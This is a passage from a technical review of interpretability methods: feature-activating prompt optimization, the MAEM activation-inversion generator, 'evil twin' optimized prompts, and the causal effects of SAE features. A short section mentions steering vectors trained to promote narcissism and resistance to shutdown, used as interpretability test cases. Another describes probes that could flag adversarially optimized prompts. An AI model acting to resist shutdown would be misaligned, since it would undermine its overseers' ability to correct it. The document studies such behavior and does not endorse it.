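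Cardoso and colleagues argue that ADAPT's interpretable prompts are direct evidence that the search finds meaningful patterns rather than exploiting artifacts. But a prompt can contain a meaningful pattern and also exploit artifacts. Raters would reasonably give a high score to a prompt that contains "magnet", even if the odd tokens around the word supplied much of the activation.

A researcher could test whether a fluency penalty makes GCG prompts rely more on the feature's natural route, meaning the earlier components that activate it on its corpus examples. The researcher would ablate those components while the model processes prompts made with and without the penalty. If the feature's activation falls by a larger share on the penalized prompts, those prompts rely more on the natural route. This could be true even if people find both sets equally easy to interpret.

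### Features with poor corpus examples

Researchers most need optimized text for features with few, weak or confusing corpus examples, but the rating study is least informative about these features because its scale largely measures agreement with the corpus. A real trigger that the corpus lacks can score at most 4 if it differs from the examples, and raters who don't recognize it might give it a 1. The activation ratio is also less useful for these features, because even a mediocre prompt can activate the feature more than a weak top passage does.

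The study suggests that when a feature has good corpus examples, researchers don't need to discard a strongly activating prompt just because it is disfluent. But in that case, they can already learn much of what the feature tracks from those examples. When the examples are poor, researchers have no reliable pattern to check the prompt against, and the study doesn't show whether a fluency penalty would help. The penalty might make an unfamiliar trigger easier to spot by removing the clutter around it, but it might also exclude the trigger altogether if the feature responds to something like the misspelling "exmaple".

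A more demanding test would have raters describe the feature from optimized prompts alone, without seeing the explanation or corpus examples, and then measure how well each description predicts the feature's activation on new natural text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran an automated version of this test. The text came from a trained generator and was about as fluent as ordinary writing. Descriptions based on it identified 38% of the new passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus passages. The team attributes the gap mainly to a lack of variety in the generated text, which a fluency penalty would not correct.

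Until someone runs such a test on prompts found with and without the fluency penalty, researchers studying a poorly documented feature have good reason to search both ways and to try any trigger that only the unpenalized search finds in ordinary sentences.

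## Activation inversion: text from a trained generator instead of a penalty

EPO and ADAPT search for text with a fluency penalty, because the search can produce gibberish. Another approach is to train a language model that already writes fluently to generate text that activates a given target. In 2026, De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained such a generator for the open model Qwen3.6-27B. They call it a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM). It takes a vector as input and writes text that should move Qwen's activation toward that vector.

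### Reading an activation through its inputs

Finding inputs that produce a given activation is called activation inversion. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, proposed that an activation encodes whatever those inputs have in common. For an activation $z$, they consider the set

$$B_\epsilon(z) = \{x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon\},$$

where *f*(*x*) is the activation that input *x* produces, *D* is a distance and *ε* a tolerance. If every sentence in the set has John as its subject and the sentences differ in all other ways, the activation encodes that the subject is John.

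They trained a small generator to write members of this set and ran the original model on each one to check its distance. In one case, the model had learned to count how often a letter occurs in a string. Strings generated from the activation at a late position contained various letters but kept the right count, so that activation had retained the count and mostly dropped the letter. Activation patching confirmed how the count reached that position. The patches came from strings that differed in one character, so they tested how the model counts, but not whether it processes generated strings in the usual way.

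Their generator learned to reproduce the text that produced each activation. Training rewards a MAEM for matching the activation vector itself, so the target can also be an SAE direction that no single text produces.

### How a MAEM learns

The MAEM starts as a copy of Qwen. The researchers insert the target vector *v* at a placeholder token after the second layer, scaled to the size of the activation there. In the first stage, they train it on 8 million vector-text pairs. Half the vectors are activations from layer 42 on web text, each paired with the 8 to 64 tokens that led up to it. The rest are SAE encoder and decoder directions, each paired with passages that strongly activate the corresponding feature.

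The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 941,000 vectors, again half activations and half SAE directions. The MAEM writes eight texts for a vector, and the original Qwen processes each text without the inserted vector. The reward is

$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos(v, h_t(x)),$$

where $h_t(x)$ is Qwen's layer-42 activation at token *t*, and only the last 16 tokens count during training. Apart from a very small charge for length, the reward contains nothing else. It has no fluency penalty and no term that keeps the MAEM close to the model it started from.

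### Where the fluency comes from

The text is therefore fluent because the generator starts as a model that already writes well and is then trained on web text. The targets probably help too, because they are activations from real passages, and generating similar text is an easy way to reproduce them.

Neither guarantees fluency. If the reward included the usual penalty for departing from the starting model, training would target the distribution that Zhou and colleagues sample from, which always downweights improbable text. Without that penalty, the starting model's probabilities affect only where training begins. De Schamphelaere and colleagues acknowledge that the MAEM could still produce degenerate text that scores well, and that they haven't tested how far they can push the objective before the text degrades.

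Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, observed such degradation in a related generator. They rewarded the generator mainly for text from which another model could answer questions about the original passage. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of outputs made up at least half of repeated phrases rose from 0.6% before this optimization to 28% after four rounds, even though the answers kept improving. A penalty on cross-entropy might not have prevented this, since repetitive text is easy to predict.

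De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured the MAEM's fluency on 400 activations from passages outside its training data. An independent model, Gemma-4-31B, computed the probability of each output and of the passage that produced the activation. The outputs were slightly more probable than the passages, with a log probability 0.08 higher per token and a perplexity about 8% lower.

The measure of the match was centred cosine, which subtracts the average activation from both vectors first. All activations share a large common component, which would otherwise make unrelated texts look alike. The centred cosine was 0.80 for a single output and 0.87 for the best of 64, and choosing the best output didn't reduce fluency. The closest passages in a corpus of 10 million tokens were about as fluent but reached only 0.60.

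The outputs were somewhat less coherent than expected from their probability. Claude Sonnet 5 compared each output with its source passage and judged the source more coherent about twice as often as it did the output. Half of all pairs were ties, so the output was at least as coherent as the source in 67% of pairs.

The main comparison of methods used 486 other activations, on which the scores were slightly lower:

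| Source of the text | Average centred cosine |
|---|---|
| MAEM, one text | 0.76 |
| MAEM, best of 64 | 0.85 |
| Natural language autoencoder, better of two | 0.61 |
| Best passage in 10 million tokens | 0.57 |
| EPO | 0.40 |
| GCG | 0.39 |
| Untrained Qwen with *v* inserted, best of eight | 0.19 |

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation. A second network then reconstructs the activation from that description. The descriptions were not meant to reproduce the activation themselves. EPO and GCG were each given only one search, from random tokens, on 64 of the activations. Those searches still took 280 and 82 times as much computing, respectively, as generating 64 texts with the MAEM, not counting the MAEM's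 training.

### Why only approximate inversion leaves a choice

If the tolerance *ε* were zero, the source text would almost certainly be the only matching input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that two different prompts almost surely produce different last-token activations.

For any two different prompts, the squared distance between these activations is a very smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have no chance of landing in. It isn't zero for all weights, because some weights give the two prompts different activations. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that gradient descent doesn't move randomly initialized weights into that set. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in six models and found no pair with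 identical activations.

They also built an algorithm that recovers the text exactly when given the activations at every position. Each activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the algorithm can identify the first token, then the second, and so on. It recovered all 100 GPT-2 prompts they tried. A MAEM receives the activation at only one position, and they leave efficient exact recovery from a single activation to future work.

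Exact recovery also makes mistakes easy to detect. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) found that the mismatch accumulated over a ten-token prompt was about ten orders of magnitude larger when GPT-2's text was recovered wrongly than when it was recovered correctly. A cosine similarity of 0.87 does not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones.

Exact inversion would be of little use for interpretation, because the researcher usually knows the source text already. The tolerance lets other texts into the set, and these show which changes hardly affect the activation. In one of De Schamphelaere and colleagues' examples, the source text is a researcher's explanation of how milk varies between mothers, and it stops at "milk from different mothers contained". One of the MAEM's texts, which scored 0.87, is about gut bacteria and includes "guts from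 different mothers contained different bacteria".

### What a cosine of 0.87 leaves over

Suppose both centred activations are scaled to length 1. The generated text's activation is then

$$\hat h = 0.87\,\hat v + \sqrt{1 - 0.87^2}\;u \approx 0.87\,\hat v + 0.49\,u,$$

where *u* is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the target. The remainder is more than half as long as the matching part and accounts for 24% of the squared length. Any difference that the activation records between milk and guts must lie there, apart from a difference in overall size, which the cosine ignores.

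Later layers also receive the remainder, and its effect could vary at the same score of 0.87. If it were spread evenly over the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen's activations, it would contribute about 0.007 along each one, which might have little effect. It could also lie entirely along one dormant direction, contribute 0.49 there, and change the output in a way that the source passage doesn't.

A large remainder isn't itself a sign of unnatural text, since the human-written corpus passages that scored 0.60 leave a remainder of 0.80. Judging whether text is natural requires knowing whether the remainder points in a direction along which natural activations vary, and the cosine doesn't measure that.

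The score also covers only the best-matching token. Later layers use attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, whose activations may be quite different from those in the source passage. A researcher could copy the generated text's activation at the best-matching token into a run on the source passage and see whether the predicted next word changes. This would test the remainder at that token but not the differences at earlier tokens, which affect the output only when Qwen processes the generated text itself.

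### Matching one direction or the whole activation

Matching a whole activation still constrains text much more than maximizing one feature. The invented string of stray brackets, for example, gave the refund feature a measurement of 7 by moving the activation 35 units along an unusual direction. If the encoder column has length 1, the string's cosine with it is at most 7/35, or 0.2. A search for the highest measurement would accept the string, but a search for the highest cosine would prefer any text that reaches 7 with a shorter activation, because any part of the activation unrelated to the target lowers the cosine.

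This advantage shrinks when the target is an SAE direction. A natural activation contains many features at once, so even a genuine trigger has a fairly low cosine with any one of them. The target also doesn't specify what else the activation should contain.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested 512 features from an SAE that they had not used in training. With eight texts per feature, the MAEM activated the feature 89% of the time and produced a higher activation than the top passage from 10 million tokens 31% of the time. It activated the rarest quarter of the features only 62% of the time.

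### Triggers the generator misses

A generator trained on ordinary text may never write odd text that does activate a feature, such as the misspellings that EPO found. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not test this directly, but they examined which features the MAEM fails to activate. In a larger sample, it failed on 1.6% of features for topics, 40% of features for numbers in a particular format, and 57% of features for the position of whitespace.

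The triggers for the features that the MAEM missed are not especially rare. These features fired a median of 2,760 times in a scan of 61 million tokens. Another language model, given 16 corpus passages for each feature instead of the vector, activated 85% of the rarest quarter. De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that the vector alone doesn't convey the structure in which such a feature fires.

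A gradient search may do better than the MAEM on single features. In an earlier run, GCG reached higher cosines than the MAEM. That run used different features and an older version of the MAEM, so it is only weak evidence that fluent generation helps less with single features than with whole activations.

### Plausible text for the wrong content

When the MAEM fails to activate a feature, it still writes coherent text about something related. Its eight texts for such a feature have a typical similarity to one another of 0.77, compared with 0.80 for a feature it can activate. Similarity between the texts is therefore poor evidence that the MAEM has succeeded. Running Qwen on the texts reveals the failure, because the feature stays inactive.

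Wrong details are harder to catch. One prompt was a question about which ocean borders the country most famous for Carnival, which the researchers took to be Brazil. Given the activation at the end of the prompt, the MAEM wrote similar questions, but seven of its eight texts named Jamaica. Another prompt concerned Indonesia without naming it. The MAEM's texts named Indonesia and the natural language autoencoder's suggested Australia or New Zealand, but their cosines were similar. The MAEM's scores peaked at the final "at" and were near zero at the country's name, so they could not be used to check the country.

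Zhao and colleagues found that generators trained to answer questions about an activation invented many more details than their own generator, which reconstructs the text first. Given activations from one-sentence clinical summaries, the question-answering generators made up a patient's name in 87% to 99% of cases. Theirs did so in 10%, but it rarely recovered the correct name either.

A low score is some evidence that a direction has no meaning, since the MAEM's texts for random directions barely aligned with them. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not report how fluent these texts were or whether readers would find a theme in them.

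But correct text can also have a low score. De Schamphelaere and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to produce certain words after a trigger, such as "rage, hate, destroy" after "Norway". Each fine-tuned version produces these words by writing one vector into the residual stream. Given that vector, the MAEM used at least one of the words in 85% of its texts, compared with 2% of the top corpus passages. But its best texts had an average cosine of 0.066 with the vector, about the same as the best corpus passages have with random directions.

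These texts work as descriptions of the vector, even though they barely activate it. But for a version that produces "glacier, tundra, permafrost", the MAEM generated texts about acidic soil and biodiversity, and none of the 16 contained a correct word. Since the texts for all these vectors scored close to the random level, a researcher who didn't know the answers could not have used the score to tell the correct texts from the plausible but wrong ones.

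### Known effects of direct edits

De Schamphelaere and colleagues also used steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. They fine-tuned 119 of them to promote behaviors such as narcissism or resistance to being shut down. Because these vectors have a known effect on the output, they are the closest thing in these experiments to a causal check. A judge shown eight of the MAEM's texts picked the right behavior from ten options 84% of the time, compared with 51% for corpus passages.

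The MAEM's text can therefore show what a vector does downstream, but in both experiments the effect came from writing the vector directly into the activations. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not test whether Qwen behaves more narcissistically after processing the text the MAEM generated for the narcissism vector. They also ran no ablation or patching on the generated text, so it is unknown whether the text activates a feature by the same upstream route as natural text, or whether the feature then has its usual effect.

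## Optimized prompts that match a natural prompt's output

Several studies have compared how language models process optimized and natural text, but they optimized the text for an output instead of a feature. The goal was to find a prompt that makes the model give a certain answer, or continue as it would after a particular natural prompt. The resulting prompts are usually unreadable, but each has a natural counterpart with a similar purpose or effect, so a researcher can run the model on both and look for differences inside it.

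### An early claim about separate pathways

In *Unnatural language processing* (2023), Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni studied two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, on factual questions such as which continent a place belongs to. Each prompt combined the name of the place with a template, and the model supplied the answer. Human templates were ordinary phrases such as "belongs to the continent of". Discrete templates were strings of five tokens found by AutoPrompt, an earlier gradient search similar to GCG. Continuous templates were sets of five vectors that didn't have to correspond to real tokens, so they couldn't be entered as text.

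For the continent question, the discrete template "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" worked better than the human one. The averages for OPT-1.3b show the same pattern:

| | Human | Discrete | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.8% | 46.1% | 58.0% |
| Perplexity | 400 | 30,300 | – |
| Output entropy | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Share of attention values that make up 90% of the total | 30.8% | 28.7% | 29.4% |

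Output entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It was lower after the machine-made templates, which means the model was more confident. The last row measures how widely attention spreads over the input. OPT-350m's attention spread less widely with the continuous templates (23.2%) than with the human ones (34.4%), but this difference almost disappeared in the larger model.

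Kervadec and colleagues also recorded which neurons were active. For two templates of the same kind, 33% to 66% of the neurons that were active for either template were active for both. For templates of different kinds, the overlap was only 13% to 26%. The pseudocode in their appendix also compares each template with itself, which gives complete overlap. If the averages include those comparisons, they overstate the similarity within each kind. But linear classifiers could distinguish the kinds at every layer, even on tasks absent from their training data.

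To characterize these neurons, Kervadec and colleagues picked those that were typical of one kind of template and had a large gradient with respect to the output, then listed the Wikipedia tokens that activated each one most strongly. In OPT-350m, the neurons typical of human templates responded to words such as "why", "noticed" and "really". Those typical of discrete templates often responded to programming terms such as "iterator", and those typical of continuous templates to punctuation and code. The researchers suggested that only natural prompts use a "genuinely linguistic circuit".

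This evidence is too weak for a claim about circuits. In OPT-1.3b, it consists of six neurons for human templates and four for discrete ones, and those four also responded to ordinary words such as "extreme" and "capital". A large gradient means that a small change to the neuron would affect the output, but not that the neuron is necessary for the answer. Kervadec and colleagues ran no ablations, and they acknowledge they don't know how neurons for punctuation could help retrieve a fact. The templates also differed greatly in accuracy, so some neurons may have differed because the model was giving different answers.

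### Matching the continuations

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, compared natural and optimized prompts more closely by pairing each natural prompt with an optimized one that leads to similar continuations. They used 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Pythia, Qwen and SmolLM families. They also trained a small model on children's stories, using whole words as tokens so that its optimized prompts would contain no broken characters.

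The method comes from *Prompts have evil twins*. The researchers sample continuations $d_1, \ldots, d_n$ from the model after a natural prompt $p^*$. GCG then searches for a prompt *p* that minimizes

$$d_{KL}(p^* \| p) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[ \log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p) \big].$$

This estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If a continuation has a probability of 0.02 after the natural prompt and 0.01 after the optimized one, it contributes log 2, or 0.69, to the sum. A divergence of 0 would mean that each continuation has the same probability after both prompts.

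In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues kept optimized prompts with a divergence of at most 10 from the natural prompt. This is less strict than an exact match, but the divergence adds up differences over all the tokens in a continuation. They also gave GPT-4 continuations of "Describe the star formation process" and asked it to guess the prompt. Its guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", was readable and on the same subject but had a divergence of 16.3. A garbled prompt ending in "cation of stars efect" was closer to the original, with a divergence of 4.4.

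### Influential and rare tokens

Melamed and colleagues calculated each token's influence score by removing the token and measuring the divergence between the full prompt and the shortened one. One natural prompt was "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." Its optimized counterpart was a list of mostly unrelated words, including "Bananas goat Jazz Tom", that also ended in a period. That period scored 16.2, while the next most influential token, "Bee", scored 2.8. In the natural sentence, the period scored 14.8 and "Tom" 7.7.

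Most natural prompts and most optimized prompts had one token with an outsized effect. In the base models, which were not trained as chat assistants, this token was most often punctuation. Nouns were the largest group among the less influential tokens. The models therefore depend on similar kinds of tokens in both kinds of prompt, even though the prompts look very different.

The optimized prompts contained more tokens that are rare in the training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest that the model has learned little about such tokens, which may give them a stronger signal during the search. A simpler explanation is that most words in any vocabulary are rare. The story model's vocabulary has 46,137 words, so a search that ignores frequency will mostly try rare ones. The search had no fluency penalty, which would have favored common words.

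### Probes that detect optimized prompts

Melamed and colleagues then tested whether a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the model's internal state. At each layer, they took the activation at the last token and calculated

$$\Delta_j = \bar{h}_j^{\,\text{natural}} - \bar{h}_j^{\,\text{optimized}},$$

the difference between the average values of unit *j* on natural and on optimized prompts. A unit here is one coordinate of the residual stream. They kept the units with the largest differences and trained a linear classifier, known as a sparse probe, on those alone.

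The probes were highly accurate even with few units. To check that probes couldn't separate just any two sets of prompts, Melamed and colleagues also trained them to distinguish natural prompts from other natural prompts, and natural prompts from randomly generated ones. Accuracy on both baselines was close to chance.

The first baseline shows that the method doesn't find spurious differences between similar sets. The second is harder to interpret, because Melamed and colleagues don't explain how they generated the random prompts. If these were strings of random tokens, a probe should have easily separated them from sentences. Until that is clear, we can't conclude from this baseline that the probes detect something specific to optimization rather than just gibberish.

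The probes may also rely on details that have little to do with how the model produces its output. Some optimized prompts end in odd tokens such as "?)." or "$),", and the activation at the last token contains information about which token it is. A provider could still use such a probe to flag suspicious prompts, as Melamed and colleagues propose, but its success wouldn't show that it detects the computation that makes those prompts work.

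### Zeroing the units that differ

The most important experiment tested whether the distinguishing units matter more for optimized prompts than for natural ones. Optimized prompts are more sensitive to changes in their tokens, so Melamed and colleagues expected them to be more sensitive to changes in these units too. They set the top units to zero in one layer at a time and measured how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. They made these direct edits while the model was processing optimized text, which most causal checks don't do.

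Zeroing these units had a larger effect than zeroing random ones. But in most layers of each model, it disrupted the predictions about equally for natural and optimized prompts. In some models, the effect on both was stronger in the first and last layers. For example (with invented numbers), if zeroing the units replaced four of the ten most likely tokens after a natural prompt, it typically replaced about four after an optimized prompt. George Washington University's *Intriguing properties of language models*, a summary of the group's work, puts the result under the heading "No causally distinct subspace".

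This result is evidence against the simplest version of the separate-pathways claim. If the units that distinguish optimized prompts formed a special pathway for them, zeroing those units should have hurt optimized prompts much more than natural ones. The probe alone would have suggested such a pathway.

However, the result doesn't show that both kinds of prompt use the same route, partly because zeroing a unit removes much more than the difference between the prompts. Suppose a unit averages 10 on natural prompts and 12 on optimized ones. Setting it to zero removes 10 from one run and 12 from the other, which may disrupt both about equally, even if the optimized prompt works only because of the extra 2. The ranking makes this more likely, because a raw difference in averages favors units whose values are large on every prompt. A more precise test would set the unit to 10 while the model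 processes the optimized prompt, which removes only the extra 2.

Zeroing units can also disrupt both prompts equally even when the model computes their outputs differently. For example, an optimized prompt may lead to the right answer through attention heads that the natural prompt doesn't use, but if both routes then pass through the same late unit, zeroing that unit disrupts both. The optimized prompt's route may instead be spread over hundreds of units, so that zeroing a few hardly affects it. The number of changed predictions also doesn't show whether the same predictions changed for the same reason.

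### Divergence in the middle layers

Melamed and colleagues also compared each pair of prompts layer by layer. At a given layer, they applied the model's final step directly to the last token's activation, skipping the later layers, to get a provisional prediction of the next token. They then calculated the KL divergence between the two prompts' predictions.

In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions were similar in the early layers, moved apart in the middle layers, and converged sharply in the last few. In the base models, the predictions differed more from the start but also converged late.

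The predictions converge late largely because of how the researchers chose the prompts. They searched for prompts with similar outputs and discarded those whose outputs were too different, so the predictions had to converge by the end. The similarity in the early layers of the instruction-tuned models may come from a chat format. If the prompts were inside one, both would end with the same token, and the early layers may not yet have brought in much information from the rest of the prompt.

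The divergence in the middle layers is more informative because the search didn't require it. But it is measured by applying the model's final step to middle-layer activations, which may store information in a form that this step can't decode. Two activations could therefore contain the same useful information and still give different provisional predictions. Like the comparison of activations in image models, this measure describes the internal states without testing which parts of them produce the output.

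### Tokens that the prompt doesn't need

Some internal differences may come from tokens that have no effect on the output. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied this in six models, mainly Pythia-6.9B. They used GCG to find ten-token prompts that produce exactly the same continuation as a Wikipedia passage. They then deleted tokens one at a time as long as the continuation stayed the same.

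One natural passage, which ended "Robert Humanick of Slant Magazine wrote" and an opening quotation mark, led Pythia to write that the film is a mess but worth seeing. An optimized prompt that produced the same continuation included "pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics". Pruning removed "proper" and "SP 184" but kept "critics" and the final quotation mark. Much of the apparent nonsense was there only because the search had to fill ten positions.

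Pruning shortened 73% of the optimized prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens. The share ranged from 27% for OLMo-7B-Instruct to 86% for Pythia-12B. The last token could almost never be removed, and the pairs it formed with the continuation's first token were about as common as pairs in natural text. Most pairs of neighboring tokens within the optimized prompts never occurred in the training data.

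Rakotonirina and colleagues then tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. They distinguish key tokens, which have few substitutes, from fillers, which are also necessary but have many unrelated substitutes. The substitutes for key tokens often had related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". This suggests that the model used the word's ordinary meaning, even though the prompt around it made no sense. But only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word in the continuation, and the link in meaning was usually weak.

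Rakotonirina and colleagues ran the same tests on the natural passages. They could shorten more than 99% of them, removing 61% of the tokens on average and often leaving telegram-like text. The last token was again the most important. Natural text therefore contains unneeded tokens too. Shuffling the remaining tokens ruined both kinds of prompt, so neither worked as a simple list of keywords.

*Prompts have evil twins* seems to contradict these findings, probably because the studies used different measures. In that paper, replacing single tokens with a placeholder for unknown words affected the optimized prompts more than the natural ones, and very few tokens in the optimized prompts had no effect. Rakotonirina and colleagues checked only the most likely continuation, which can stay the same even when a token changes the probabilities of many others. Inserting a strange placeholder is also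 a different test from deleting a token. A token that looks removable may therefore still affect the model in ways that pruning doesn't measure.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found more evidence that models pick out keywords in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They searched for garbled versions of short texts that a model could translate back, then asked five other models questions about the content. The models answered 80% of questions correctly from the garbled texts, 98% from the originals and 54% from shuffled words mixed with noise. Deleting one of the original words from a garbled text usually affected the model more than deleting another token. But the search started from the original words and worked much less well without them, so the result shows that models can use keywords amid noise, not that optimized text always works this way.

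Pruning unneeded tokens from prompts is an easy control for internal comparisons. These tokens change the activations, so a probe may detect them even though they play no part in producing the output. Researchers could prune both prompts in each pair, then repeat the probe and the ablation. If the probe's accuracy fell sharply, it had mainly been detecting unneeded tokens. If it stayed high, the difference between the prompts would more likely involve tokens the model uses, though the model might still produce the output in the same way for both.

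### Testing whether two routes are the same

Structural differences can mislead researchers even when they trace the computation itself. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to predict "D". They used common tokens for some sequences and rare tokens for others, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and contained different connections.

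The model appears to copy rare and common tokens by a similar mechanism, even though the extracted circuits differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that connections specific to one frequency range also improved performance on tokens from the others. A core of connections common to most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Activations from one range also worked when the researchers copied them into runs on another. Repeating the extraction within a single range produced different circuits as well, so much of the variation came from the extraction method.

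Optimized prompts contain many rare tokens, so a researcher could easily make the same mistake with them. Transferring a circuit would be a better test than comparing its parts. The researcher would find the circuit that produces the output for a natural prompt, disable everything else, and run the optimized prompt through it. If the model still produces the output, that circuit is sufficient for both prompts. The researcher would need to keep only the circuit's own connections, not everything its components send to the rest of the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping the extra connections could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

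They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorized answer after another. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests detected the difference. Melamed and colleagues reported no comparable check, so it's unclear how large a separate pathway would have to be for zeroing the top units to reveal it.

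There may also be no single circuit for natural prompts to compare with. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for individual sentences in which the model has to predict who receives something, such as "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit depended strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2, while in Pythia-160M it depended on smaller changes in wording. The attention heads also received different information in different groups of sentences, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different mechanisms for identifying the right person.

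This doesn't contradict the copying study, because Franco and colleagues varied the form of the sentence, while the copying study varied only how common the tokens were. But it means one natural prompt is a poor baseline. If the model uses a different circuit for an optimized prompt than for its natural counterpart, the difference is remarkable only if it exceeds the differences among natural prompts for the same task.

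### From matching outputs to activating features

These results can't answer the same question for text optimized to activate a feature. A search for prompts with similar continuations constrains the output but no particular feature, while a search for feature-activating text constrains the feature but not the output. The text it finds could therefore activate the feature through the natural upstream route and still have an unusual effect on the output. Finding that an output-matching prompt uses the natural circuit would not rule this out.

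The experiments also say little about fluent text, because none of their searches for unreadable prompts included a fluency penalty. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that this omission is why such prompts are unreadable. The researchers therefore searched for a question *q* that is likely in itself as well as likely to lead to an answer *a*, by minimizing

$$-\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(q).$$

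The second term is a fluency penalty. On Llama 3.2 1B, GCG with this penalty still produced gibberish when it started from random tokens, but it produced much more fluent questions when it started from the output of a model trained to write questions backward from their answers. Prompts are therefore unreadable partly because the search fails to find fluent ones, even when the objective rewards fluency.

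Nando Tezoh and colleagues got the most fluent results by sampling from the distribution of likely questions instead of searching for the best one. The sampled questions led to the target answer with slightly less confidence than the original questions did. For the answer "Sebastian Vettel", one sampled question was about the most professional racing driver of the current century, while the original was about the winner of a particular French Grand Prix. A fluent prompt can therefore lead to the target answer even when its meaning differs from the original's. Nando Tezoh and colleagues did not compare how the model processes the two questions internally.

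Pruning transfers to feature-activating text more directly than the other methods, because it needs only a score to preserve. A researcher could delete tokens for as long as the feature keeps, say, 95% of its activation. If a text contains a refund request and some clutter, only the request might remain. But pruning would hardly shorten the invented list that begins "oboe gravel Tuesday", in which 35 unrelated features each add 0.2 to the refund feature's activation of 6. If each word activates one of these features, deleting one word lowers the activation to 5.8, and deleting a second lowers it to 5.6, below the threshold of 5.7. Interference would be a likely explanation if the remaining text is long and every word contributes a little, but none concerns refunds. A short, sensible remainder would identify the words that cause the activation, but not the upstream route by which they cause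 it.

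## Sparse autoencoder features: testing whether the activation affects the output

Pruning can identify which words in a prompt activate a feature, but not how the feature affects the output. To test that, a researcher could remove the feature while the model processes the optimized text and record how the output changes. The result is hard to interpret without first measuring the feature's effect on natural text. If removing the refund feature doesn't change the output on the oboe list, the list may have activated the feature in a way that has no effect on later layers, or the feature may have no effect on genuine complaints either.

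### Why activations don't reveal effects

It is tempting to assume that a feature that fires on a subject also makes the model write about it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that records of activations and outputs on natural text can't generally settle this. Let *F*(*x*) be the output for an activation *x*, such as the logit of "refund". Suppose a direction ζ is perpendicular to every difference between the activations that a set of natural texts produces, and let $x_1$ be one of those activations. Now define a second function:

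$$F'(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1).$$

The added term is zero for every natural text in the set, so the two functions agree on all of them. But removing feature *i* subtracts $z_i d_i$ from *x*, which adds $-z_i\,(\zeta \cdot d_i)$ to the change in *F′*. If $d_i$ is not orthogonal to ζ, this extra change can have any size and either sign, depending on the length and sign of ζ. Removing the feature could therefore raise the logit under one function and lower it under the other.

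A large, varied corpus leaves fewer such directions than the groups of at most eleven prompts that Guo and colleagues used. A researcher with access to the model can also avoid the problem by making the edit or by estimating its effect from the gradient as $-z_i\, d_i \cdot \nabla F(x)$.

A feature whose activation accounts well for a model's output may have little effect on that output. In one example from Gemma 2 9B, picked after the results were known, the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method had ranked 39 features by how well their activations accounted for the output on natural prompts. Removing the top feature barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. In ablations of single features across four pairs of models and sparse autoencoders,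 predictions from the gradient got the direction of the change right in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with only 17% to 35% for predictions from a regression on natural activations.

### What activates a feature and what it promotes

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two sides of a feature separately. They applied the model's final step directly to the feature's decoder row and kept the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest triggers that are among these 20 tokens. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model processed the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculated

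$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p,$$

where *p* is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, *r* is its rank and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is *P* with the feature amplified minus *P* without it. For a token near the top of the ranking, *P* is almost equal to its probability.

They scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both. About 60% had an output score below 0.01.

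A feature with a low output score can still affect the output. One feature in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if it were continuing from the word "primary". The score didn't capture this effect because the 20 tokens used to compute it were variants of "primary" itself. The test also directly sets the feature's activation to a very high value on an unrelated prompt, and the resulting effect may differ from what the feature contributes when text activates it.

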